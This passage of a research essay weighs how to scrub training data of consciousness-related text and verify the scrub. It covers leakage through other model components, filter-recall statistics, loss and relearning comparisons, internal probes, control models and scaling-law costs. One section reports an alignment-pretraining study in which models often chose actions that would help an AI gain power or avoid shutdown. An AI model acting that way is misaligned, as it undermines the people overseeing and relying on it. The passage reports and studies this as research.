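Many AI systems join several separately trained models, and filtering the data for one doesn't change the others. In Gideoni and colleagues' study, for example, the image-describing systems consist of an image model, a language model, and an adapter that converts the image model's output into a form the language model can use. The image model and the language model had each learned about zebras, pizzas and toothbrushes in earlier, separate training. The researchers filtered only the captioned pictures used to join the models, deleting pairs whose caption named such an object or whose picture seemed to show one.

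The joined systems mostly failed to name the missing objects. The larger one, with seven billion parameters, detected them in 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% when trained on the full data. A much smaller one detected them in 1.2%, compared with 84.0%. One answer described a "black and white striped giraffe". But the larger system's language model still recognised the missing objects when the researchers questioned it in words alone, with questions such as "What is a zebra?"

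A tester who had shown this system only pictures might have concluded that it had no concept of a zebra. A tester could make the same mistake about consciousness if a developer scrubs the data for one stage of training but starts from an existing language model. The concept would still be in the language model, and a differently worded question might bring it out.

Preferences can also pass from one component of a system to another. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used number sequences to give a model a favourite animal, then used that model to interpret an image generator's text prompts. The generator drew the animal more often, but preferences for colours and styles didn't carry over.

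A developer can avoid all this by building a text-only system and training every part of it from scratch on the scrubbed corpus. Adding an image model would mean scrubbing its captions too. A search tool would be worse, since the system could look up "consciousness" during the test.

### Post-training data and the test itself

Post-training is the most direct route because its dialogues can state the concept outright. It is also one of the easiest to control because it uses so little text. At 250 words a minute, about 20 people working full time could read all 0.65 billion tokens of OLMo 2's fine-tuning data in a year. A scrubbed model would probably need much less data to learn to answer questions.

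Reading the dialogues may miss traces of the concept if another model is used in training. Developers often use an existing model to write example answers or to judge which of two answers is better. That model has learned about consciousness from people, and its choices could reward the scrubbed model for sounding like someone with feelings, or like a chatbot that denies them. Human judges pose the same problem, but a developer can give them written rules and check their decisions.

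Šekrst found that tuned models mostly lose their trained self-description without the chat formatting, which suggests a partial check: testing a scrubbed model with and without that formatting. If the model talked about inner experience only with the formatting, post-training would be the likely source. If it did so either way, the tester would have to consider other sources, though some trained habits might persist without the formatting.

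A prompt can influence a model even more than fine-tuning does. *Consciousness Cluster* reports that GPT-4.1's preferences on other matters changed after it was fine-tuned to claim that it was conscious. When an unmodified GPT-4.1 was told in its opening instructions to act as if it were conscious, its preferences generally shifted in the same directions, and much more strongly. The paper also tested an existing template for AI agents that includes the line "You're becoming someone." GPT-4.1 had been trained on plenty of human writing that showed it how to play the part, and a scrubbed model wouldn't have been. But a tester who copied such a template without thinking would still be telling the model what kind of thing it was supposed to be.

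The questions can also reveal the concept. "What is it like to be you?" implies that being you is like something. The forum commenter explained that thinking goes on in people's minds before they speak, which introduces a private inner process in a single sentence. A scrubbed model could probably use such an explanation well, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did with biology passages in the prompt.

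Testers can limit this by asking the least revealing questions first and starting a new conversation for each one, so that nothing carries over. They should explain consciousness, as Sutskever proposes, only after recording the model's unaided answers. They should also publish every prompt in full, including the opening instructions, so that anyone can see how much of the model's answer was already in the question.

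## Checking that the concept is absent

Researchers who train "vintage" language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date, already have to check large corpora for later material. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The researchers had screened the documents for anachronisms with a classifier, but the finished model still named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and had picked up some details of the Second World War. A team with a corpus scrubbed of talk about mental states has a harder job, because careful readers will disagree about which sentences describe experience, and they can't settle it by looking up a date.

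It makes sense to start with the checks that need no training run, because if the team finds a leak after training, it has to delete the text and train the model again.

### Searching the kept text

The quickest check is to search the kept text for every word and phrase on the removal list. With a prebuilt index, a search can cover the whole corpus. Šekrst used such an index to count exact phrases in Dolma, a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens, and found "I don't have feelings" about three times per billion tokens. At that rate, a corpus of four trillion tokens would contain around 12,000 copies. The phrase is about 60 times as common in OLMo 2's fine-tuning dialogues as in Dolma, so the team should search the post-training data too.

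The team should also search for copies of what it removed, because documents often appear in several places on the web and a filter may catch only some of the copies. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) searched all of OLMo 2's training text for runs of at least 40 words shared with documents they had chosen as new to the model, and found that 156 of those documents weren't new. The search could miss shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps, as they point out, and paraphrases are the main worry at level 2.

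Even the list of tokens needs checking. Developers normally build it from a sample of text and give common words their own tokens, so a list borrowed from an existing model would probably include "consciousness". In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building their token list from the filtered corpus.

### Planted passages

If the independent tester in the LessWrong plan plants enough passages, the team can also estimate the filter's recall. If the filter misses a share $q$ of such passages, it catches all $n$ of them with probability

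$$(1-q)^n$$

This probability falls to 5% when $q$ is about $3/n$. So if the filter catches all 3,000 planted passages, the team can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1 in 1,000 passages of that kind. In the earlier example of a 15-trillion-token corpus, that rate would still allow 150,000 missed passages.

The estimate depends on which passages are planted. A filter that catches 3,000 philosophy essays may still miss most diary entries. The tester should use human writing held back from the corpus, including letters, novels and children's questions, and should insert some single sentences into harmless documents, like the line about coriander in the soup recipe. The team should report recall separately for each kind. If it changes the filter after a round of planting, it needs fresh passages for the next round, since the new filter may fit only the old ones. It must also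 remove any planted passages that the filter missed.

### Random samples

People should then read a random sample of the kept documents, because the team may not have thought of every kind of passage to search for or plant. By the same formula, if readers find no target text in 10,000 documents, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, that is about 3 million documents with target text. If they find one such document in the sample, the limit rises to about 4.7 million.

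Reading more documents lowers the upper limit on how many in the corpus could still contain the concept, but slowly. At 500 words per document and 250 words a minute, one person would need about two months of full-time work to read 10,000 documents. Lowering the limit to 1,000 documents in the whole corpus would mean reading 30 million, which would take about 500 years of full-time work.

Readers also miss some of the target text. If they notice only 80% of it, the limit of 3 million becomes 3.75 million. The team can measure how much readers miss by planting a few target passages in the sample.

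The readers would use their time better by concentrating on suspicious documents. The team could rank the kept documents by how close they came to being removed and give the readers 10,000 chosen at random from the top million. If none of these contains target text, at most about 300 documents in that million do. But the other 9.999 billion documents still need their own sample, and they probably include the plainly worded passages that every filter misses.

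### Questioning the trained model

Testing a trained model can expose leaks that earlier checks missed. Luo and colleagues trained a model of about seven billion parameters on text from 1700 to 1913, then asked it about events before and after the cutoff. An early version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to a volume of the Journal of the House of Representatives, which had probably passed the date filter because the series began in 1789.

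A weak model can seem to lack a concept whether or not the concept was in its training text. Luo and colleagues put the same questions to a smaller model trained on text up to 1875. It gave no fully correct answers about later events, but it gave none about earlier events either. A team testing whether a model lacks the concept of consciousness should therefore also ask about other abstract subjects that the team left in the corpus. If the model can't explain those, its failure to explain consciousness is very weak evidence that the concept is absent.

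A model can also do better than chance on a subject it has never read about. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested models on economic growth for dates after the models' training text ended. Some scored as high as 0.64 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect answers give 1, because dates and eras are clues. Questions about consciousness will contain clues too. One way to measure their effect would be to ask similar questions about an invented concept and see how often the model picks the intended answer.

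### Comparing prediction loss

The next check compares how well the scrubbed model and the baseline model predict texts about consciousness. Both training corpora must exclude these texts, or the baseline will have an unfair advantage. If the filter worked, the scrubbed model should have a clearly higher loss on them.

The raw difference between two models can mislead because it includes general improvement as well as the effect of training on a particular text. Banaei and colleagues repeated the last stage of OLMo 2's training with 0.135% of the tokens replaced by documents they chose, then compared the result with the original model. The new model was better at predicting the research papers they had inserted, but also at predicting research papers that neither model had trained on. This general improvement (about 4% more probability per token) was larger than the extra gain from training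 on a particular paper (about 2%).

The team therefore needs matched texts, similar in style and difficulty but about something else. If $L_S$ is the scrubbed model's loss and $L_B$ is the baseline's, the useful number is

$$(L_S-L_B)_{\text{consciousness}}-(L_S-L_B)_{\text{matched}}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the scrubbed model's loss is 0.5 higher on essays about consciousness and 0.1 higher on essays about justice. Then 0.4 of that 0.5 increase is specific to consciousness.

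Unfamiliar words could account for much of that 0.4. A model trained on text without the word "qualia" will give it almost no probability, even if it could predict the rest of the essay well. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by adjusting for each token's overall probability before measuring the loss. They also checked the loss on each token to see whether a high average came from a few extreme values. For level 2, the team could go further and use test passages that contain only words from the scrubbed corpus.

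Shilov and colleagues also expressed a model's loss as an amount of text. They trained ordinary models on children's stories in English plus known amounts of stories in Spanish, and plotted the loss on Spanish text against the amount of Spanish in training. They used this curve to show that a model made by another removal method had learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 Spanish tokens.

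A team removing text about consciousness could draw a similar curve by adding known amounts of that text back into its corpus, but it wouldn't know how much the corpus already contained. If the first additions lower the loss sharply, the corpus was probably almost clean. If they make no difference, the model may already have learned the same things from text the team missed. Texts about consciousness share most of their words with ordinary English, so I also expect the loss to respond less to added text than it did for Spanish, where even a few missed stories quickly lowered it.

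### Teaching the model the missing topic

A model with hidden knowledge of a topic should catch up quickly when someone finally teaches it. To check this, the team fine-tunes a copy of the scrubbed model on texts about consciousness and counts the tokens it needs to match the baseline's loss. (It has to be a copy, because the original still has to take the test.)

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did this with medicine. They ranked the documents in FineWeb-Edu by medical content, removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of the tokens, and trained models from scratch on the rest. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted other PubMed text as well as a model of the same size trained on the unfiltered data. The table shows how many million PubMed tokens this took.

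| Parameters | Documents removed | Medical tokens hidden | Documents removed, plus suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Document filtering added very little resistance at the largest model size. The model caught up after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel and about 0.0005% of its pretraining data.

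That sounds as if the filtered model had known most of medicine all along, but there is another explanation. The unfiltered model had learned its medicine from web pages, and nobody had fine-tuned it on PubMed. The filtered model could gain a lot just by learning how medical papers are written. Shilov and colleagues got a very different result when they removed biology from Wikipedia and later taught it back with Wikipedia's own biology articles. Their filtered models needed 85 to 92 million tokens, around 900 times as many. The two studies also differ in model size, subject and method. (Each of Shilov and colleagues' fine-tuning steps used 260,000 biology tokens, so they couldn't have measured a recovery as fast as the one in *DETER*.)

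A relearning figure therefore means little unless the team can compare it with the figure for another model taught in the same way. The team should also teach with one kind of text, such as essays, and measure the loss on another, such as diaries, so that picking up a style doesn't count as learning the concept.

A filter with 99% recall could leave 150 million tokens in a large corpus, 1,500 times as much text as the medical model needed. But missed passages probably teach a model much less per token than fine-tuning does, so the *DETER* result may overstate their effect. Fine-tuning delivers its text all at once, at the end of training. When Banaei and colleagues scattered documents through a training stage, those inserted early had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end.

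Suppression, shown in the last column of the table, would defeat the purpose of a consciousness test, even if it gave a cleaner result. Glarou and Jaggi interrupted pretraining every 50 steps to train the model against the medical text they had removed. If a team did the same with text about consciousness, the model would have processed the text it was meant never to see. If it then said nothing about experience, its silence would be as uninformative as a chatbot's trained denial.

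### Looking inside the model

A model might represent a concept internally without mentioning it in its answers. Classifiers can search the model's internal activity for the concept. Kaiser and Enderby used such classifiers to test models with up to 120 billion parameters. Anthropic has found patterns of activity in Claude that are each linked to a particular word and can appear even when Claude doesn't write that word.

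A scrubbed model has no word for consciousness, so the team would have to use examples to search for the concept. It could write pairs of sentences with similar vocabulary, where only one sentence in each pair depends on the idea of private experience, and train a classifier to distinguish the two kinds using the model's internal activity. If the classifier also worked on new pairs with different wording, the model might have the concept. But the classifier could have learned the distinction from the examples, so the team should repeat the procedure on an untrained network and on other filtered models.

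If the team finds something that looks like a representation of experience, it could come from a leak. It could also be what the test is meant to detect, since a conscious model might well form a concept of its own experience without reading about it. Fast relearning is ambiguous for the same reason, since the conscious system Sutskever imagines would also recognise the description of consciousness immediately.

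This makes it dangerous to use these checks for quality control. If the team kept only the models that seemed to lack the concept, it would throw away the models most likely to pass. A safer rule is to call something a leak only when the team can point to the text it came from. Dai and colleagues' method of ranking training sentences by influence could help find that text. If the team deleted the suspect sentences, trained again and no longer found the representation, those sentences were probably the source.

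The rule will sometimes let a leak through. Luo and colleagues' model said that the International Labour Organization was established in 1919, six years after the model's training cutoff, and they haven't yet found the source. A leak is the only plausible explanation in that case. But if a model talked about consciousness and the team couldn't trace the source, it could have learned the concept from a leak or arrived at it independently. The team should report the finding without trying to train it away.

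### Control models

To interpret these results, the team needs to know how removing a concept normally affects a model. Finding this out means training more models in the same way on differently filtered text, which adds to the cost.

| What the control corpus lacks or adds | What a comparison with the scrubbed model shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the baseline model) | The total effect of the filtering |
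| Lacks an equal amount of random text | Whether the effect comes from having less text or from which text is missing |
| Lacks an unrelated concept, such as love | Whether models generally rebuild missing concepts from what remains |
| Lacks consciousness talk, with known amounts put back | Whether passing answers become more common as missed text increases |

The random text should come from the same kinds of writing as the target text. Otherwise the scrubbed model might differ from the control because it has read fewer novels and diaries. Even with matched text, filtering can have side effects. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) reports that changing a training corpus can make a very small model lose a grammatical rule, even when the change deletes no examples of that rule. So a scrubbed model may show no sign of a concept even though its filter missed text about it.

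The LessWrong plan suggests a control model whose corpus lacks a different philosophical concept. Commenters proposed love, and one argued that this experiment should come first. If a model trained without any talk of love can infer the concept from weddings, letters and wills, it wouldn't be surprising for a model to infer consciousness from similar traces. If the model trained without talk of consciousness recovers that concept but the control doesn't recover love, the result is more interesting, though consciousness might just be easier to infer, or its filter might have missed more text.

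Love is an imperfect control. It has more outward signs than experience does, which should make it easier for a model to reconstruct from the remaining text, and phrases like "I'd love to" will cause many false alarms. Love is also a feeling, so a conscious model might get the idea from its own experience, as it might with consciousness. I would add a control that isn't a mental state, such as ownership or luck, because with only one control the team couldn't tell whether a difference was unusual. The team should test each control filter with planted passages and aim for similar recall across filters, or the comparison will mostly measure differences in filter quality.

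### Can critics always allege another trace?

Sceptics can always say that the model found subtler patterns in the remaining text, as the critic of Schneider's test predicted. The best available reply is to set the pass criteria before training, then publish both the kept and the removed text.

Fixing the criteria in advance stops the team from deciding afterwards that an ambiguous answer was a pass. *Natural Ungrokking* is a useful example because it set its thresholds and predictions in advance and reported failures alongside successes. For a consciousness test, the team should also ask critics beforehand which answers would count and which passages they would regard as leaks. Critics who agree to that list can still raise new objections later, but the list will make it clear which objections are new.

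If the team publishes the training text, critics can search it for the passage that supposedly taught the model the concept, and the team can test the claim by removing that passage and retraining a smaller model. Critics might also suspect that the published corpus isn't the one the team used. Banaei and colleagues' method can partly check this. With a closely matched comparison model, about 13 pairs of similar documents gave them an 80% chance of detecting that a model had trained on a collection. The method is much weaker for single documents.

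Even if a sample of 10,000 documents contains no target text, the published corpus could still contain millions of passages that the filter missed, so somebody will almost certainly find some. If one such passage were enough to void the result, passing the test would be practically impossible, so the criteria must say in advance how much missed text is tolerable. The models trained with target text put back can help set that limit. If ten times as much missed text makes passing answers much more common, missed text is a likely explanation for the original pass. If it makes no difference, that explanation is less likely, although the original amount may already have been enough to have its full effect. Filtering more strictly and training again would help to settle that.

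I think this reply works well against claims that particular passages or kinds of text carry the concept. It doesn't work against the claim that all human writing carries it, however thoroughly the writing is filtered. But that objection applies to every version of the experiment, including Sutskever's lessons about balls and castles, since the teachers would be human.

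## What removal does to the model's abilities

Removing more text leaves fewer leaks for a sceptic to find, but it also leaves the model less to learn from. A smaller corpus makes the model slightly worse at everything, and losing whole kinds of writing can make it much worse at particular tasks, such as working out why somebody in a story slammed a door. Researchers can roughly estimate the first effect. There is much less evidence on the second, which matters more for a consciousness test.

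### Less text

Developers predict the effect of a smaller corpus with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. The best-known one comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss after training, $N$ is its number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since no model can predict every next word. $A$ and $\alpha$ set how much a limited number of parameters adds to the loss, and $B$ and $\beta$ set how much a limited amount of text adds. Filtering changes only the last term, the data term, if the remaining text is of the same kind.

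Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that DeepMind's fitting procedure had stopped too early, and they estimated the constants again. Their values are $E=1.8172$, $A=482.01$, $\alpha=0.3478$, $B=2085.43$ and $\beta=0.3658$. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the data term is

$$\frac{2085.43}{(1.5\times 10^{13})^{0.3658}}\approx 0.032$$

The table compares this with two smaller corpora, and with the results from DeepMind's constants ($B=410.7$ and $\beta=0.2849$).

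| Training tokens | Data term, constants from Besiroglu and colleagues | Data term, DeepMind's constants |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 0.032 | 0.072 |
| 1.5 trillion | 0.073 | 0.139 |
| 150 billion | 0.170 | 0.269 |

With the newer constants, removing 90% of a 15-trillion-token corpus raises the loss by about 0.04, so the model gives the correct next token about 4% less probability on average. Removing 99% raises the loss by 0.14 and lowers that probability by about 13%.

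A developer can make up for lost text with a larger model, but only up to a point. By the same formula, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens would do as well as one with 7 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion. (DeepMind's constants give 26 billion parameters instead of 15 billion.) With only 150 billion tokens, a model would need more than 400 billion parameters to match that performance.

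These figures are rough. DeepMind's runs used between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, so the first two rows of the table depend on extending the curve well past the data, which is risky. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) refitted four published sets of training results, including the one from Besiroglu and colleagues, and looked for other curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When those curves were extended to much larger runs, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Losing 90% of a huge corpus does modest damage under both sets of constants in the table, but the second decimal place in these figures isn't reliable.

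The formula also assumes that the developer tests the model on the same mixture of text it trained on. A level 4 corpus, with no verbs of perceiving, thinking or wanting, would consist largely of code, tables and technical reference material. Such text may well be easier to predict than ordinary web pages, so a model could have a low loss on it and still be unable to hold a conversation.

### Repeating what is left

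A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) compared two training runs of a model with 8.7 billion parameters, one with a single pass over 178 billion tokens and the other with four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second run's final loss was only 0.5% higher. Further passes kept helping up to about 16, but added very little after that. In some runs with 44 passes, the loss started to rise partway through training.

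Training four times on the same 150 billion tokens would therefore be nearly as good as training once on 600 billion fresh tokens. With the newer constants, the fresh tokens would recover about half of what the model lost when its corpus shrank from 15 trillion tokens to 150 billion, and the repeated tokens slightly less.

Larger models get less out of repetition. According to *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), the cost of repeating depends on

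$$z=\frac{(R-1)N_{\text{total}}}{U}$$

where $R$ is the number of passes, $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of parameters and $U$ is the number of different tokens in the corpus. The 8.7-billion-parameter model had a $z$ of about 0.6. To keep $z$ that low over four passes, the trillion-parameter model in the LessWrong plan would need about five trillion different tokens. The order of the repeats and the choice of what to repeat also affect their value.

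Repetition has a drawback specific to this test, because four passes over the corpus will train the model four times on any passage about consciousness that the filter missed. A developer could reduce this risk by repeating only the documents that the filter scored as safest, but these would probably be the driest ones, so repeating them would further increase the share of manuals in the corpus.

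### Which text supports social reasoning

Some kinds of writing contribute much more than others to a given ability. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues studied this in the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 (*Capability Provenance in Language Models*, 2026). They sorted a sample of 5.68 million training documents into 576 categories, each pairing one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats. Then they estimated how strongly the documents in each category had pushed the model towards the right answers on four multiple-choice tests. One was SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, such as how someone will react to a friend's remark. The others covered science reasoning, scientific knowledge and social science.

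Writing about literature and social life helped with SocialIQA but, on average, hurt the other three tests. The most helpful category was an odd combination of literature and customer support, which presumably includes booksellers' help pages. Creative writing as a format made almost no difference, so the pattern isn't explained simply by stories teaching social skills.

To check these estimates, the researchers used unlearning, which is extra training that makes a finished model worse at predicting chosen documents. For each topic, they made the model unlearn the documents that they had rated most influential for a test, and compared the damage with that from unlearning random documents on the same topic. The literature documents, for example, were up against other literature documents. Matlin and colleagues give the typical difference across all 24 topics:

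| Test | Extra accuracy lost by unlearning the influential documents |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 percentage points |
| Scientific knowledge | 0.20 |
| Social science | 0.17 |
| Science reasoning | −0.26 |

Only the result for SocialIQA is clear. It supports the idea that social reasoning depends on identifiable kinds of text, and that a filter could damage it by removing them. But the experiment doesn't measure what would happen to a model trained without literature. Unlearning alters a model that has already been trained on the full corpus, whereas a new model might learn the same skill from the remaining text. Unlearning the influential documents also did more damage than unlearning random ones in two other models, but different categories mattered in those models, so literature's role may be peculiar to OLMo's corpus. Ai2, which develops OLMo, warns against concluding that more literature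 simply gives better social reasoning.

Of the 20 text categories that helped most with SocialIQA, ten were conversational, with plenty of "I" and "you", and ten were longer explanatory texts such as guides. A level 2 filter, which removes only descriptions of experience itself, would leave most of both groups. A level 5 filter, which removes first-person narration, would remove much of the conversational text.

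### Filtering out talk about AI

Filtering out biology and medicine left general ability mostly intact, but those subjects have little to do with how a model behaves in conversation. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed a subject closer to the one in a consciousness test. They wanted to know whether models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly.

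The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included longer and higher-quality documents. For the filtered model, they used a keyword list to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. This flagged 9.30% of the web text and 7.88% of the later text. They filled the gap by repeating documents that had passed the filter, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same total amount. They tested the models on thousands of imaginary situations, each with a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one that would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or reach some other goal.

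On questions based on articles about AI safety, the unfiltered model chose the harmful action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On questions based on a textbook, the figures were 40% and 22%. Adding text had a larger effect than filtering. When the researchers left the corpus unfiltered but added invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text, the rate on the article questions fell to 9%.

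The filter had much less effect on ability. After identical post-training, the two models scored as follows.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Easy science questions | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| School mathematics | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Physical common sense | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Following instructions | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Obscure facts | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Letters within words | 0.33 | 0.28 |
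| Average | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The largest drop is on a test of handling the letters within words, a skill with no obvious connection to AI. The researchers could run only one training run per condition, so differences this small may be due to chance.

This is the best available evidence about level 2, because the filter removed a similar sort of text, on a subject that is spread across fiction, journalism and research and that affects how the model acts in its role as an AI. A team preparing a consciousness test would remove some of the same documents, including stories about computers with feelings. The result suggests that level 2 removal would leave the model about as capable, but that standard tests could miss a large change in how it behaves when someone addresses it as an AI.

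### Instructions and conversation

Both models learned to follow instructions from 2.15 million ordinary assistant conversations that weren't filtered for talk of mental states. A scrubbed model couldn't be trained on those conversations, because they would teach it how an assistant describes itself. The instruction-following score therefore shows that filtered pretraining doesn't spoil ordinary post-training, but it doesn't show how well post-training would work on filtered conversations.

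Some evidence suggests that missing knowledge needn't make a model harder to train. Rathi and Radford taught models when to refuse requests, and found that those pretrained without medical tokens generalised better from this training than an unfiltered model did. But refusing is a simple response, and a tester needs a model that can also keep track of a discussion, ask what a word means and object to a leading question. None of these experiments measured those abilities over a long conversation.

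### Understanding other minds

One part of conversation is keeping track of what the other person knows. Psychologists often test this in children with a false-belief task, such as this one:

> Mia puts a key in a drawer and leaves the room. Tom moves the key to a jar. Mia comes back for the key. Does she open the drawer first, or the jar?

The answer is the drawer, because Mia didn't see Tom move the key. Neither the story nor the question contains a verb of seeing, knowing or thinking, so a level 4 model would have all the words it needs, but it might still answer incorrectly. Its corpus would still describe people who go to the wrong platform or try a shop that has closed. From these examples it might learn that people act on the last thing that happened in front of them, though the corpus would contain no explanation of why they do.

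Current models rely partly on explanatory words such as "thinks". *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 open models on false-belief tasks and found that spelling out what a character "thinks" changed their answers. A model without that word would lack the cue, but the results don't show whether it would do worse or rely more on the events. Testing this would require a model trained at level 4, and none of the studies discussed here included one.

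### Corpora restricted from the start

Instead of filtering the web, a developer could start with a corpus that contains less talk of mental states. Several projects show what models can learn from restricted text, although their makers restricted it for other reasons.

**Simple synthetic stories.** In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft Research released TinyStories, a collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with fewer than ten million parameters trained on it wrote several paragraphs of fluent and mostly consistent story. TinyStories shows that models can learn grammar and simple narrative from very little text. The approach is close to Sutskever's idea of teaching a system about balls and castles.

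These stories presumably contain almost no philosophy of mind, but they do use everyday mental vocabulary. Their characters are happy, sad or scared and want things, so a level 3 filter would remove much of their content. A developer could have a model write new stories without those words and discard any that broke the rule, which is easier with a story of a few hundred words than with a novel. But the model writing them would still have learned about consciousness from people. A model trained on them would also know only what the stories contained, and a model that can continue a story about a lost ball may not be able to discuss whether two people see the same red.

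**Small-corpus competitions.** The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train the best model they can on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. The larger limit is roughly the amount of language a child hears before adolescence. The standard corpus has included speech to children, film subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles. The better entries do well on tests of grammar.

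A training set of 100 million words is appealing for a consciousness test because people could read all of it, which would give more assurance than checking a sample or using a classifier. At 250 words a minute, the reading would take about 6,700 hours, so four people working full time could check every sentence within a year.

Speech is full of mental vocabulary. People talking to small children often ask what they want and whether something hurts. Removing explicit talk of consciousness by hand would take out little of the corpus, but removing everyday words like "want" and "hurt" would leave very little dialogue. At 100 million words, the corpus is also too small for current methods to produce a model that can discuss an unfamiliar idea, though it would suit the fast learner that Sutskever wants to wait for.

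**Old text.** Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English from before 1931, is a much more capable example. Levine and colleagues compared it with a "modern twin" that had the same design and used the same amount of computation, but was trained on web pages. Talkie did about as well on basic language understanding and numeracy. It did worse on knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. So a model can gain a general command of language without training on any modern writing.

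That is encouraging, but old books describe mental life as much as new ones do. Talkie's corpus includes books, newspapers and periodicals, and writing from the period, from novels to psychology, contains text that each level of removal would target. William James described the stream of thought in 1890, and the philosopher C. I. Lewis gave "qualia" its modern sense in 1929. A date limit removes chatbot transcripts and recent arguments about machine consciousness, but almost nothing else that the test needs to exclude.

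Talkie's conversational training is a useful model for post-training. Levine and colleagues avoided modern chat data by turning etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias into questions and answers. They then trained Talkie on a range of tasks with Claude as the judge, which raised its average score for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on conversations between Talkie and Claude. A consciousness test could copy the first step after filtering the source books, but it would need people to judge the model's answers and converse with it in the later steps. The rise in Talkie's score gives some idea of how much work those people would have to do.

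The project also found that damaged text slows learning. Models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. A level 3 or 4 filter that left many gaps in the text might slow learning in a similar way, though deleted sentences and blanks aren't the same as scanning errors. The scaling formula doesn't account for this effect because it counts garbled and clean tokens equally.

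**Encyclopedia text.** Kristina Šekrst's *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* compares GPT-3 with WikiBERT, a comparison that might show what happens when a model learns mainly from impersonal writing. Asked "Did anyone survive the Titanic?", WikiBERT gave a plain factual answer, while GPT-3 had invented details when asked about the disaster's last survivor. Šekrst concludes that limiting subjective text prevents invention, but also prevents anything that resembles conscious thought.

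The comparison settles little, because the two models do different jobs. Šekrst used a question-answering version, which Hugging Face, its host, describes as a tool for extracting answers from documents that the user supplies. A program that picks out a phrase from a page can't write a diary, whatever its training data, and Šekrst acknowledges that the design can't generate new text. The model was also trained on more than an encyclopedia. Microsoft's *bert base cased* lists its training data as English Wikipedia and 11,038 unpublished books, which could contain plenty of everyday language about thoughts and feelings.

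A proper test would train a text-generating model on Wikipedia alone, after removing explicit talk of consciousness. Biographies and plot summaries would still contain verbs such as "believe" and "want", but there would be little first-person narration outside quotations. Size would also be a problem, because English Wikipedia has only a few billion words. For six billion tokens, the newer scaling-law constants give a data term of about 0.55, roughly 17 times the figure for 15 trillion.

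**Agents that develop their own language.** The most drastic restriction is to train on no human text. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained two simple agents by trial and error on a task that they could complete only by cooperating. Each agent had access to its own state but needed information about the other's, and the two could exchange only seven different signals. Wu and Xiao gave them no word for "I" and no built-in representation of themselves.

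The agents began using signals that reported their own state, and they kept a record of that state over time. Wu and Xiao had expected both, because the task requires the first and the agents' memory makes the second more likely. More surprisingly, when each agent received an echo of its own message, the agents learned to detect when the echo differed from the intended message. Wu and Xiao describe this as self-monitoring but do not claim that the agents experience anything.

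These agents have no mental vocabulary to copy, which completely solves the filtering problem, but they also have no language in which anyone could ask them about swapped colours. Wu and Xiao propose more complex environments, which might lead to richer languages, and suggest that language models could help interpret those languages, but that would bring back the original difficulty. A language model trained on human writing might translate a signal as "I feel" because a person would say that, and a sceptic would then have to ask whether the mention of feeling came from the agent or the translator.

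### The trade-off at each level

The table below combines the two kinds of loss. The second column uses the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues and starts from 15 trillion tokens. The assumed share of documents removed is 5% for level 1 and 10% for level 2. Nobody has measured the level 2 share. The figures for levels 3 and 4 use the earlier estimates that deleting sentences would leave 39% and 17% of a newspaper's sentences.

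| Level | Added loss from having less text | What the model would probably do worse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Philosophy and science of consciousness | Less than 0.001 | Discussing the mind as a subject | Measured for other technical subjects |
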